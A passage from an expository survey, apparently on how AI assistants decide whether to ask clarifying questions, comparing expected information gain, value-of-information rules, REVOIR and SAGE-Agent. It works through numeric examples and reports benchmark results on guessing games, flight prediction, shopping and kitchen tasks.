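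Suppose the right list is worth 1, a list with the wrong columns 0.9 and a list with the wrong dates 0, and ignore the marketing department. Acting now is worth 0.58. A reliable answer about the dates raises this to 0.96, and one about the columns raises it to 0.60. The value of information is therefore 0.38 for the question about dates and 0.02 for the question about columns. With the question cost of 0.1 from the flight example, only the question about dates is worth asking.

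The Battleship rule for asking or shooting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the Captain considers only the question with the highest EIG. Suppose the best shot is at D4, with a 40% chance of a hit, and answers are reliable. A question that splits the boards evenly has an EIG of 1 bit but might raise the chance of a hit only to 42%, so the Captain would shoot. Asking whether there is a ship at D4 has an EIG of 0.97 bits. If the answer is yes, the next shot is certain to hit. If the answer is no, suppose another square has a 35% chance of a hit. Averaged over both answers, the chance of a hit is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 61%. This question would be well worth asking, but the Captain never considers it because its EIG is lower.

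EIG also doesn't determine when to stop asking. An assistant that is 99% sure of one reading can still gain 0.08 bits from a reliable answer, and by EIG alone, any positive gain is better than none. A separate rule has to set the limit. In Battleship, the limits are the 15-question cap and the comparison with the next shot. Qiu and colleagues stop once one query is probable enough or no differences remain. Kobalczyk and colleagues ask a fixed number of questions and leave it to other methods to decide whether a request is ambiguous and when the assistant knows enough.

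As with Intent-Sim, a possibility missing from the samples can't affect the score. If all 20 animals on the model's list are mammals, asking whether the animal is a mammal has an EIG of zero. Choudhury and colleagues found that models tend to be overconfident in a few possibilities, even when the prompt asks for variety. They therefore ask the model for varied batches of candidates, remove duplicates and any that contradict earlier answers, and weight the rest equally. With these precautions, choosing questions by EIG raised success at 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask questions.

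Giving a model a complete list of possible answers can help more than improving its choice of questions. In one of Hu and colleagues' diagnosis tests, with only five possible diseases, GPT-4 was right 44.2% of the time without the list. Uncertainty of Thoughts raised this to 49.1%, the list alone raised it to 91.3%, and the two together raised it to 97.0%. In troubleshooting, with 153 possible faults, the list alone added only 5 percentage points to GPT-4's success rate, and Uncertainty of Thoughts then added another 24. Choosing questions well helps more when there are too many candidates to go through one by one.

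### When identifying the intent is the whole task

Computing EIG required only the candidates and their probabilities, while the calculation for the sales list required someone to decide how much worse the wrong dates are than the wrong columns. This is an advantage when nobody can make that judgment, or when an assistant is learning about a user before it knows what it will do with the answers. For instance, Choudhury and colleagues got better film recommendations by using EIG to choose questions about a user's tastes.

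EIG also loses little when every wrong guess is equally bad and the task ends once the assistant has identified the right candidate. Grand and colleagues tested such a task, a version of Guess Who? in which a model had eight yes-or-no questions and one guess to identify one of 100 characters. Choosing questions by EIG, with nothing else changed, raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate from 30% to 45% and GPT-4o's from 61.7% to 72.9%. The same change helped much less in Battleship, where the Captain still had to decide where to fire. When the software also used the answers to choose the final guess in Guess Who?, the rates rose to 72.4% for Llama 4 Scout and 90% for GPT-4o.

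The 90% success rate also suggests that the assumed error rate was too high. Identifying one character out of 100 takes 6.6 bits. If a tenth of the answers had been wrong, eight questions could have supplied at most 4.2 bits, which is too few to succeed that often.

Information gain also predicts success when the questions are open-ended and there is no list of candidates. In Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues' *GuessingGame* (2025), one model tried to identify an object by questioning another. After each answer, a third model scored the properties the answer implied, such as being made of metal, and the researchers measured information gain as how far these scores shifted the overall belief. Across 858 games, a one-standard-deviation increase in information gain was associated with games 43% shorter. The researchers measured the gain after each answer, so the result shows that informative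 answers shorten the search, but not that a model could have predicted which questions would produce them.

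## Weighing stakes and question cost: guessing games, diagnosis, flights and shopping

A wrong guess matters far less in a game than in a medical diagnosis, and people consider such differences when deciding whether to ask. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. Participants could list every drink, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted.

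Suppose a helpful short answer is worth 1 and an unhelpful one 0. Let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, and δ the burden of listing everything. A guess is worth 1 − ε and the full list 1 − δ, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the smaller of ε and δ. A question is valuable only if the bartender is in real doubt and the list is long. People's choices fitted this, as uncertainty made them ask more when there were eight options but had no clear effect when there were four.

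In a second experiment, people rated how likely they would be to ask for clarification after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" They were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Whether there was any doubt about the instruction had a larger effect than the stakes, but people were no more inclined to ask when there were three possible cabinets than when there were two.

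### From a stated belief to a decision

Dong and colleagues turn this trade-off into a procedure that a language model can follow before each question.

1. The model states its belief, giving a probability to each candidate intent.
2. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no. In the guessing games it writes five.
3. For each candidate intent, the model predicts how the user would answer. Combining these predictions with the belief gives the probability of each answer.
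4. The software adds each imagined question and answer to the conversation, and the model states its belief again.
5. From these beliefs, the software computes each question's value of information (VoI) and subtracts the question cost.
6. If the best question has a result above zero, the assistant asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

If a correct guess is worth R and a wrong one is worth nothing, the VoI of a question is R times the expected rise in the probability of the best guess. Dong and colleagues set R to 1 for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing an illness. With a question cost of 0.05, a question about an animal is worth asking only if it is expected to raise that probability by more than 5 percentage points. For an illness, the threshold is half a percentage point.

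In one of the paper's examples, the VoI rule correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, when the model's confidence was 55%. A rule that waited for 90% confidence asked nine more questions, at a total cost of 0.45, and made the same guess. In a medical example, the 90% rule stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. At that point, complete certainty would still have been worth up to 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is 20 times the cost of a question. The VoI rule asked four more questions and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

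These stakes are still crude, because every wrong diagnosis scores zero. Mistaking appendicitis for constipation scores the same as the reverse, though a doctor would consider it worse.

### Four tasks and their scores

Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the guessing games, the model had to identify one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases, with the diseases taken from real conversations between doctors and patients. Each combined score is the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis.

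In the flight task, the model received a user's choice among three flights from each of five rounds and had to predict the choice in a sixth. The data come from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), in which each user has hidden weights for features such as airline and price. The fourth task was shopping in a simulated online store. The researchers shortened requests such as "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" to "buy a t-shirt", and GPT-4o scored each purchase from 0 to 1 against the intended product.

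The procedure was compared with four simpler methods: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needs to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. For each row of the table, the fixed number and the threshold are the best of those tried. This favours these two methods, since a designer would not know the best setting in advance. The question cost has been subtracted from all scores.

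| Task and model | Question cost | Never ask | Best fixed number | Best threshold | Told to ask when needed | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 14.40 | 11.49 | 10.26 | 14.14 |
| Guessing, GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 8.30 | 7.84 | 2.89 | 9.07 |
| Guessing, Gemini | 0.01 | 0.70 | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.96 | 7.38 |
| Guessing, Gemini | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.75 | 2.21 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
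| Flights, GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Flights, GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Flights, Gemini | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Flights, Gemini | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Shopping, GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Shopping, GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Shopping, Gemini | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
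| Shopping, Gemini | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The VoI rule leads in seven rows, ties in two and trails in three. Its advantage is clearest in the flight task, where it always leads. At the lower question cost, GPT-4.1 asked about 1.5 questions per flight and, before subtracting question costs, earned as much as it did with four fixed questions.

In the guessing games, much of the benefit comes from treating animals and diseases differently. With GPT-4.1 and a question cost of 0.05, using a 90% threshold for animals and ten fixed questions for diseases would have scored 8.96, close to the rule's 9.07. But finding that combination would have required test results, which the rule did not need.

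Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but they don't list the conditions. The count seems generous, because the method trails in three rows of this table (in one by only 0.01) and in two further tests at higher question costs.

### Worse than never asking

In those further tests, Gemini played the guessing games at five different costs.

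| Question cost | Best tuned alternative | Its score | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The lead of 1.36 at a question cost of 0.05 is the largest gain the paper reports, but the main results cast doubt on it. At the same cost, they give the rule a score of 4.05 instead of 5.01, only 0.26 higher than telling the model to ask when needed. The two sets of results also differ on never asking, which scores 0 in one and 0.70 in the other. If 0.70 is right, the rule scored 1.66 lower than never asking when the question cost was highest.

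If the assistant's beliefs are correct, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking. The assistant asks a question only if the average value of acting after the answer, minus the question's cost, exceeds the value of acting now. Each question therefore improves the average result even if the assistant asks nothing further, and this holds for any number of questions. Bad luck could cause a loss in a small sample, but a repeated loss means that the assistant overestimates what its questions are worth.

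The same failure occurs in the main results at a cost of 0.05 per question, but the combined score hides it. In the animal game, Gemini asked 4.2 questions on average and was right 15% of the time, so each game earned 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06. Guessing at once would have earned 0.01. In diagnosis, it was right half the time after seven questions and earned 4.65, compared with 0.60 for guessing at once. Because the diagnosis had high stakes, its gain more than made up for the losses from ten animal games.

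In shopping, too, asking was rarely worthwhile when the question cost was high. With GPT-4.1, about three questions raised the score from 0.54 to 0.63, or 0.03 per question. At a question cost of 0.05, the assistant should rarely have asked, but it averaged 1.74 questions and did worse than if it had never asked.

### How stated beliefs go wrong

Dong and colleagues checked calibration by comparing the probability of the model's top candidate with how often that candidate was right. The match was reasonable for animals and worse for diseases. Yet the points were lost in the animal game, so this check can't explain the failure. VoI also depends on the predicted answers and on the beliefs after each imagined answer, and the check covers neither.

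The alpaca game suggests a problem there. After the first answer, the model's stated confidence was 5%, but the computed VoI was 0.26. A yes-or-no question can at most double the probability of the best guess on average, because the leading animal after either answer had a probability of no more than 5% before the question. The VoI should therefore have been at most 0.05, or 0.10 if "maybe" counts as a third answer. The confidence figure came from a separate prompt, so the calculation may have used a higher probability for the best guess, but then the model's two estimates were very different.

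Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that such contradictions are common between conversations. They looked for "Dutch books", sets of bets at a model's stated odds that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes that cannot both happen would pay 1.1 for a pair of bets that can return at most 1. When models judged related events in separate conversations, usually more than half of the sets of judgements had this flaw. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Asking for beliefs separately after each imagined answer therefore makes inconsistency more likely.

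Filbry and colleagues also compared how models update their probabilities in 20 Questions with exact updates, calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the models' own judgements. Models that answered without reasoning first ended with a probability for the right animal more than 30 percentage points below the exact result. Reasoning closed much of the gap, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Current models may therefore run the VoI procedure better than GPT-4.1 did. Long conversations remain a risk, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updating gets worse as an interaction goes on.

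A useless answer can also make a model more confident. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added an uninformative exchange to a city-guessing game: "Is this a valid hint?" "Yes." The probability Qwen2.5-72B assigned to its answer being true rose from 52% to 67%. If a correct answer were worth 10, an increase like that would make the useless question look worth about 1.5.

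Asking whether the clues were enough to identify only one answer worked better in that test. For Llama 3.1 70B, this measure fell from 14% to 3% after the empty exchange. It was also much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, though its calibration was still poor with Qwen2.5-72B in 20 Questions.

Even random errors lead to too many questions, because the rule picks the highest of several estimates. Suppose five questions are each worth 0.04 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest estimate will average about 0.075, so at a cost of 0.05 the assistant will usually ask a question that isn't worth asking. The same bias applies at the next turn, when the assistant again picks the highest estimate.

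Errors can also lead the rule to undervalue questions. In the flight task, where each question cost 0.05, GPT-4.1 scored 0.25 when the rule used that true cost. It would have scored 0.28 if it had behaved as it did when told that questions cost 0.01.

The step that restates the belief is the easiest to fix. The model has already predicted each answer for each candidate, so the software could apply Bayes' rule to those predictions instead of prompting again. The new beliefs would then average out to the old one, which is required by the proof that information can't hurt. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for this without knowing the right answers, by checking whether the direction of a model's updates can be predicted from its starting belief, which should not be possible. Neither Bayes' rule nor this test corrects a bad starting belief. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*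 (2026) proposes to do that by calibrating confidence at every turn, given the conversation so far.

Leaving the whole decision to the model would be worse. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain on very hard questions, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or 91%, sure. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. When the researchers applied the threshold for each penalty to the models' stated confidence, Gemini 3 Flash's average score at high penalties, scaled by the penalty, improved from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved, but all still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. As with the VoI rule at high question costs, applying the rule correctly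 didn't make up for the models' overconfidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that one reason is that stated confidence may partly reflect a model's readiness to give an answer.

### Looking only one question ahead

More accurate beliefs alone might worsen results in the animal game. With 100 equally likely animals, an immediate guess is worth 0.01. After any yes-or-no question, the best guess is worth 0.02 on average, so the first question has a VoI of 0.01. If each question costs 0.05, a rule that compares VoI with cost would guess at once when its beliefs are correct. But seven questions that each roughly halve the list would identify the animal and leave a net value of 1 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.65.

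GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions and earned about 0.17 per game. It kept asking only because its estimates were too high. To do better, the rule would need accurate estimates and a way to value several questions together.

Shopping can raise the same problem. Suppose someone asks an assistant to buy a coat for their sister without giving the size or the colour, and there are two equally likely options for each. The right coat is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and a gift voucher 0.6. Without more information, the assistant would buy the voucher. It would still do so after learning only the size, because it would have a 50% chance of choosing the right coat, so asking about size alone has no value. The same is true of colour. Both answers together are worth 0.4, twice the cost of two questions at 0.1 each, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead will ask neither.

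### What "no tuning" leaves to the designer

Dong and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free, which is true in that the designer no longer has to set a confidence threshold. The VoI rule adjusts to changes in the stakes and the question cost, but someone still has to supply those values.

In these experiments, the researchers set the value of an animal and a diagnosis, the question cost, the lists of candidates and the instructions for writing questions. These choices can decide the result. For example, lowering the value of a diagnosis from 10 to 1 has the same effect on the rule as multiplying the question cost by ten. Real users don't provide such a value, so an assistant must be able to distinguish casual purchases from important ones to know which call for more questions.

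If the designer doesn't set these values, they will depend partly on the choice of model. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, had 11 models judge whether arguments from debates were worth pursuing for various purposes. Most correlations between two models' judgments were between 0.2 and 0.6. When the purpose was to argue against collectivism, Llama 3.3 70B gave one argument about multi-party systems a 1.00 probability of being worth pursuing, and Qwen2.5 72B gave it 0.00.

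The cost of a question also varies. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question and acknowledge that this simplifies the effort involved. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* adds that the cost depends on who else is waiting. In its example, one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, while another asks the same person whether two discounts can be combined. Each question delays the other, so no ranking that considers each agent separately is always optimal. In simulations, a policy that estimated these delays for each pair of tasks reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules.

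### Noticing how much is missing

The procedure can put a value only on missing information that the model's candidates and questions cover. Models often notice that something is missing but misjudge how much. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems in which a known number of facts had to come from the user. In logic problems, models wrongly judged that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly which facts it needed in more than 40% of problems with two missing, or 20% with three. Telling the models the right number helped only a little.

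The models also tended to stop before they had enough information. An unhelpful first question did little harm if the second was useful. For 12 of 14 models, the success rate was then within 5 percentage points of the rate after a useful first question. Stopping early is therefore a more serious fault than starting badly, and a rule that looks only one question ahead can make early stopping more likely.

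A model that can detect an ambiguous request doesn't necessarily ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models questions from AmbigQA. When asked to judge whether the questions were ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though many also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, no model sought clarification for more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often, although a passage can't show which meaning the user had in mind.

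## REVOIR: asking first or acting and being corrected

A model that answers an ambiguous question without asking for clarification can still learn what the user meant if the user objects to the answer. Most rules for deciding when to ask leave this out and treat the model's action as final. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues released REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), which also estimates what the assistant would learn by acting and letting the user correct it.

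### A reward that only the user knows

REVOIR treats a conversation as an *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined such a game for a person and a robot who share one reward. The reward depends on the person's intent θ, which the robot can't see. Because the robot is rewarded only when the person gets what they want, it has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach it.

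In the example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips may infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot can infer that the person values both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.04 on the first two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

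An assistant can learn from a correction in the same way. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. It could move around and place or break blocks, but it could not ask questions. In one case it built the walls too high. After the player broke a single block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Mistakes like this are easy to fix because either player can break a misplaced block. With a simulated builder, the assistant cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158 per house, and the pair finished 80% of the house instead of 71%.

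### Comparing a question with a correction

REVOIR applies the same idea to requests in words. Like Dong and colleagues' procedure, it simulates the user's replies to several questions and asks the best one only if that is worth more than acting now, after subtracting a penalty for asking. When the task is to answer a question, the model writes five possible intents as sentences and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. The software scales these ratings to add up to 1 and uses them as the belief. The model then drafts an answer and rates it against each intent. The average of these new ratings, weighted by the belief, is the expected reward of answering now.

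The new step concerns corrections. If the user can object, the model also imagines the correction that a user with each intent would make, and rates the answer it would give next. This changes the value of acting to

value of acting = R + P(correction) · (R′ − c)

where R is the expected reward of the first attempt, R′ that of the second, and c the cost to the user of making the correction. If the act is final, P(correction) is zero.

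The first Portland request shows the difference this makes, with a few more invented numbers. The user means Oregon with probability 0.7, and asking first is worth 0.9 after subtracting a penalty of 0.1 for the question. If the airline holds seats for a day without charge, the assistant can instead reserve a seat to Oregon and show it to the user. A user who wanted Maine will object, which carries a penalty of 0.15. Acting first is therefore worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.955.

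Here a correction is more trouble than an answer, but the user has to correct only 30% of the time and would have to answer every question. Acting first is better as long as 0.3 × c is less than 0.1. The other rows of the table change one thing at a time.

| Case | Value of acting first | Value of asking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat on hold, and a correction costs 0.15 | 0.955 | 0.90 | act |
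| Seat on hold, but a correction costs 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | ask |
| Seat on hold, but the user notices only 61% of wrong bookings | 0.856 | 0.90 | ask |
| Seat on hold, but only 80% of corrections lead to the right booking | 0.895 | 0.90 | ask |
| Ticket final, and a wrong one is worth 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | ask |
| Ticket final, and a wrong one is worth −10 | −2.30 | 0.90 | ask |

REVOIR makes a simplification that can bias the comparison towards acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely intent, whatever the draft answer is. Suppose four intents are equally likely, the draft half satisfies each of them, and a corrected answer would be perfect. With c at 0.1, the value of acting is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.175, which is more than the value of a perfect answer. The user will either keep the half-right answer or get a better one, but the formula counts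 the value of both. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that any answer a user corrects had almost no value, which isn't true of a half-right answer.

### The test against information gain and entropy

*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects ambiguous questions and lists the conditions that would settle what each one means. For "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", the condition might be the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 200 of these questions, which had 380 intents in total. GPT-4o-mini played the user and scored each final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the first answer ended the conversation, while in the other the user could correct the assistant up to five times.

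The experiment compared three rules that used the same kind of belief. REVOIR used the value of information (VoI), a variant called REIGN used expected information gain (EIG), and a third method asked questions until entropy fell below a tuned level. ReAct, a common way of prompting agents, had the model write a line of reasoning before each question or answer, without stating a belief.

When the first answer was final, EIG and the entropy threshold came close to REVOIR in correctness with GPT-5.4-mini, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The most complete figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Each word budget in the table is the number of words the assistant can write before its messages start to incur a penalty.

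| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions + corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |
| REVOIR, 100 words | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 200 words | 3.95 | 0.544 | 1.73 + 1.34 | 0.562 |
| EIG, 100 words | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| EIG, 200 words | 5.32 | 0.540 | 5.66 + 1.25 | 0.577 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
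| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Model shown the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | – | – |

Scores often moved by about 0.01 from one budget to the next, so most of the gaps in correctness mean little. The methods differ much more clearly in how many questions they ask. With the largest budget, EIG asked nine questions before a final answer and scored 0.536, hardly better than with two. The extra replies narrowed down the intent without improving the answer.

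REVOIR was also the only method whose total number of clarifications (questions plus corrections) fell when the user could correct it, while the totals for all the other methods rose. REVOIR's total fell at six of the seven budgets tested. At the smallest budget, it rose from 1.94 to 2.24, even though the number of questions halved.

REVOIR's first setting gained only 0.042 over answering directly, or about 0.02 per question, so with a penalty of 0.1 per question it would have been better not to ask. REVOIR's own penalty doesn't reflect this because it depends on message length. It is zero within the budget and rises to 1 at twice the budget, so a short question is not penalized, however unwelcome it is. There was also little to gain, since even a model that had seen the right answer scored only 0.619 when it put the answer in its own words.

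REVOIR also used more computing than ReAct, which scored about as well. It used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per conversation, compared with 2,600 for ReAct. At the smallest budget, REVOIR used 8,000 extra tokens to spare the user about two questions. That is probably worthwhile with a small model, but less obviously so with an expensive one.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

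Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high. Above the low setting, the model asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers attribute this to the models using the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) also found uneven gains in agent tasks, where higher effort often raised overall success but led to failures on some tasks that lower effort had solved.

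Asking less is sometimes better. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned and then answered directly, it outscored every method that asked questions. For the Santa question, it listed the actors in several film and television versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only Edmund Gwenn, from 1947. The scoring did not penalize length, which favours long lists. Still, covering every reading is often sensible when the list is short, as it was for the bartender with four drinks. It doesn't work for most actions, because a user who asks for a ticket to Portland wants to go to only one of the two cities with that name.

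Models sometimes ask more when they have more to think about. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous.

### Do people correct mistakes?

Acting first depends on the user noticing a wrong answer and objecting. To check the simulated user, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 of the conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. People accepted 64 of the 71 answers the simulated user had accepted, but rejected only 8 of the 18 it had rejected. Six of the disputed answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users might have accepted these.

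REVOIR also held up well when a simulated user sometimes gave replies like "Just go with your best guess". But vague replies are a different problem from users accepting a wrong answer without noticing.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, measured how often people miss mistakes. They gave 180 people everyday choices with stated requirements, and planted a mistake in two of every three answers. One answer proposed a smart lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. When the assistant hadn't asked any questions, participants accepted 39% of the flawed answers unchanged. The remaining 61%, used in the table above, overstates how often people catch mistakes, because some asked for changes unrelated to the mistake. Participants named the actual mistake in only 38% of cases. At that rate, holding the seat to Oregon would be worth about 0.80, well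 below the 0.90 for asking.

However, asking first made people less careful. After answering two clarifying questions, participants accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged and spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer instead of 81. They accepted 60% of mistakes in parts of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% elsewhere. Someone who has just told the assistant that they will install the lock themselves may assume it also got the delivery date right. REVOIR's calculation doesn't include this effect. The questions also had a benefit, because people accepted 76% of the correct answers instead of 61%. The participants were paid and the purchases were imaginary, so they may have checked less carefully than people spending their own money would.

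A correction can also fail because the model handles it badly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) finds that models do worse when they attempt an answer too early, and suggests that the assumptions in the early attempt conflict with what the user says later. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites evidence that conversations sometimes go just as well when the model no longer sees its earlier messages, so removing the rejected draft before trying again may help. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) notes that few studies have looked at how models respond to corrections.

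Irreversible acts are rarer than these other problems, at least for now. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions that agents took through its public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In Claude Code, new users interrupt about 5% of the agent's turns and experienced users about 9%. In about 32% of interruptions, users supply missing technical context or corrections. These figures don't measure how many mistakes users miss.

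### Breakfast for a stranger

The second test of REVOIR involved tasks with many steps. It used *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), a text simulation of a kitchen where an agent makes one of eight breakfasts for one of 16 simulated people. Each person has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and about five or six of them apply to any one breakfast. The score is the share of those preferences that the agent satisfies. Patel and colleagues also fine-tuned a model for the task with Reflection-DPO, which trains it to imitate a model with access to the preferences and to ask a question when that would help it do so.

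These are the results for people whose preferences the methods had not seen before, all with Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asking | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with other people's preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
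| Model told all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

In a second set of tests, REVOIR reached 58.8% with examples, against 44.1% for Reflection-DPO. But those examples included the preferences of the person it was cooking for, so 56.0% is a better guide to how it would do with someone new.

Much of the improvement seems to come from how REVOIR describes the person, not from its rule for asking. In one version, each hypothesis was a complete profile of someone's tastes, and the model weighed six profiles. In the version shown in the table, it listed 16 separate preferences and gave each a probability. Without examples, the complete profiles satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct, while the list satisfied 49% to 52%. Both versions used the same rule and asked roughly two questions. The list also guides the cooking directly, so good guesses would help even if the agent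 asked nothing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not test the list without questions, so it is unclear how much the answers contributed.

REVOIR may also have stopped asking too soon. The penalty per question was only 0.0005 in this test, so 20 more questions would have added a penalty of 0.01, while knowing all the preferences would have raised the score by almost 0.10. Like the assistant buying a coat, REVOIR looks only one question ahead and can miss the value of several answers together. It also assumes there will be only one correction.

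REVOIR's biggest simplification is that it asks all its questions before it starts cooking, whereas the other methods could ask at any point. If it finds halfway through that there is no oat milk, it can't ask what to use instead. The simulated person also never corrects it, so neither experiment mixed correctable and final acts within one task, although REVOIR's formulas distinguish the two. A person helping in someone else's kitchen would put the bread in the toaster without asking, but would ask about the eggs before cracking them. To do the same, REVOIR would have to compare asking with acting at every step, which it isn't yet designed to do.

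## Agents that use tools: which missing detail to ask about, and when

When an agent uses a software tool, it must supply values for the tool's *parameters*, such as the date and seat class when booking a flight. The tool's documentation lists the parameters and often the values each one allows, so the agent can work out what is missing and how many possibilities remain. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses this information in a rule for choosing questions.

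### Two blanks in a booking

Suppose a user with two payment cards on file says, "Book my Friday flight from Boston to Portland, Oregon." One of the travel tools in Suri and colleagues' tests requires the two airports, the date, the price, the seat class and a payment card. The request gives the airports and the date, and another tool can look up the price once the class is known. The agent still needs to know which class the user wants (economy, business or first) and which card to use.

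Suri and colleagues' method, SAGE-Agent, treats every allowed value of a missing parameter as equally likely. Its certainty about a call is the product of its certainties about the parameters:

certainty = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

The probability p of getting a parameter right is 1 if it already has a value, 1/n if it is missing and has n allowed values, and 0.0001 if it is missing and could be anything, such as a name. If the agent guesses both the class (three options) and the card (two options), its probability of getting both right is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) about a parameter is how much learning its value would raise this probability.

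| Question | Certainty now | Certainty after the answer | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which class? | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
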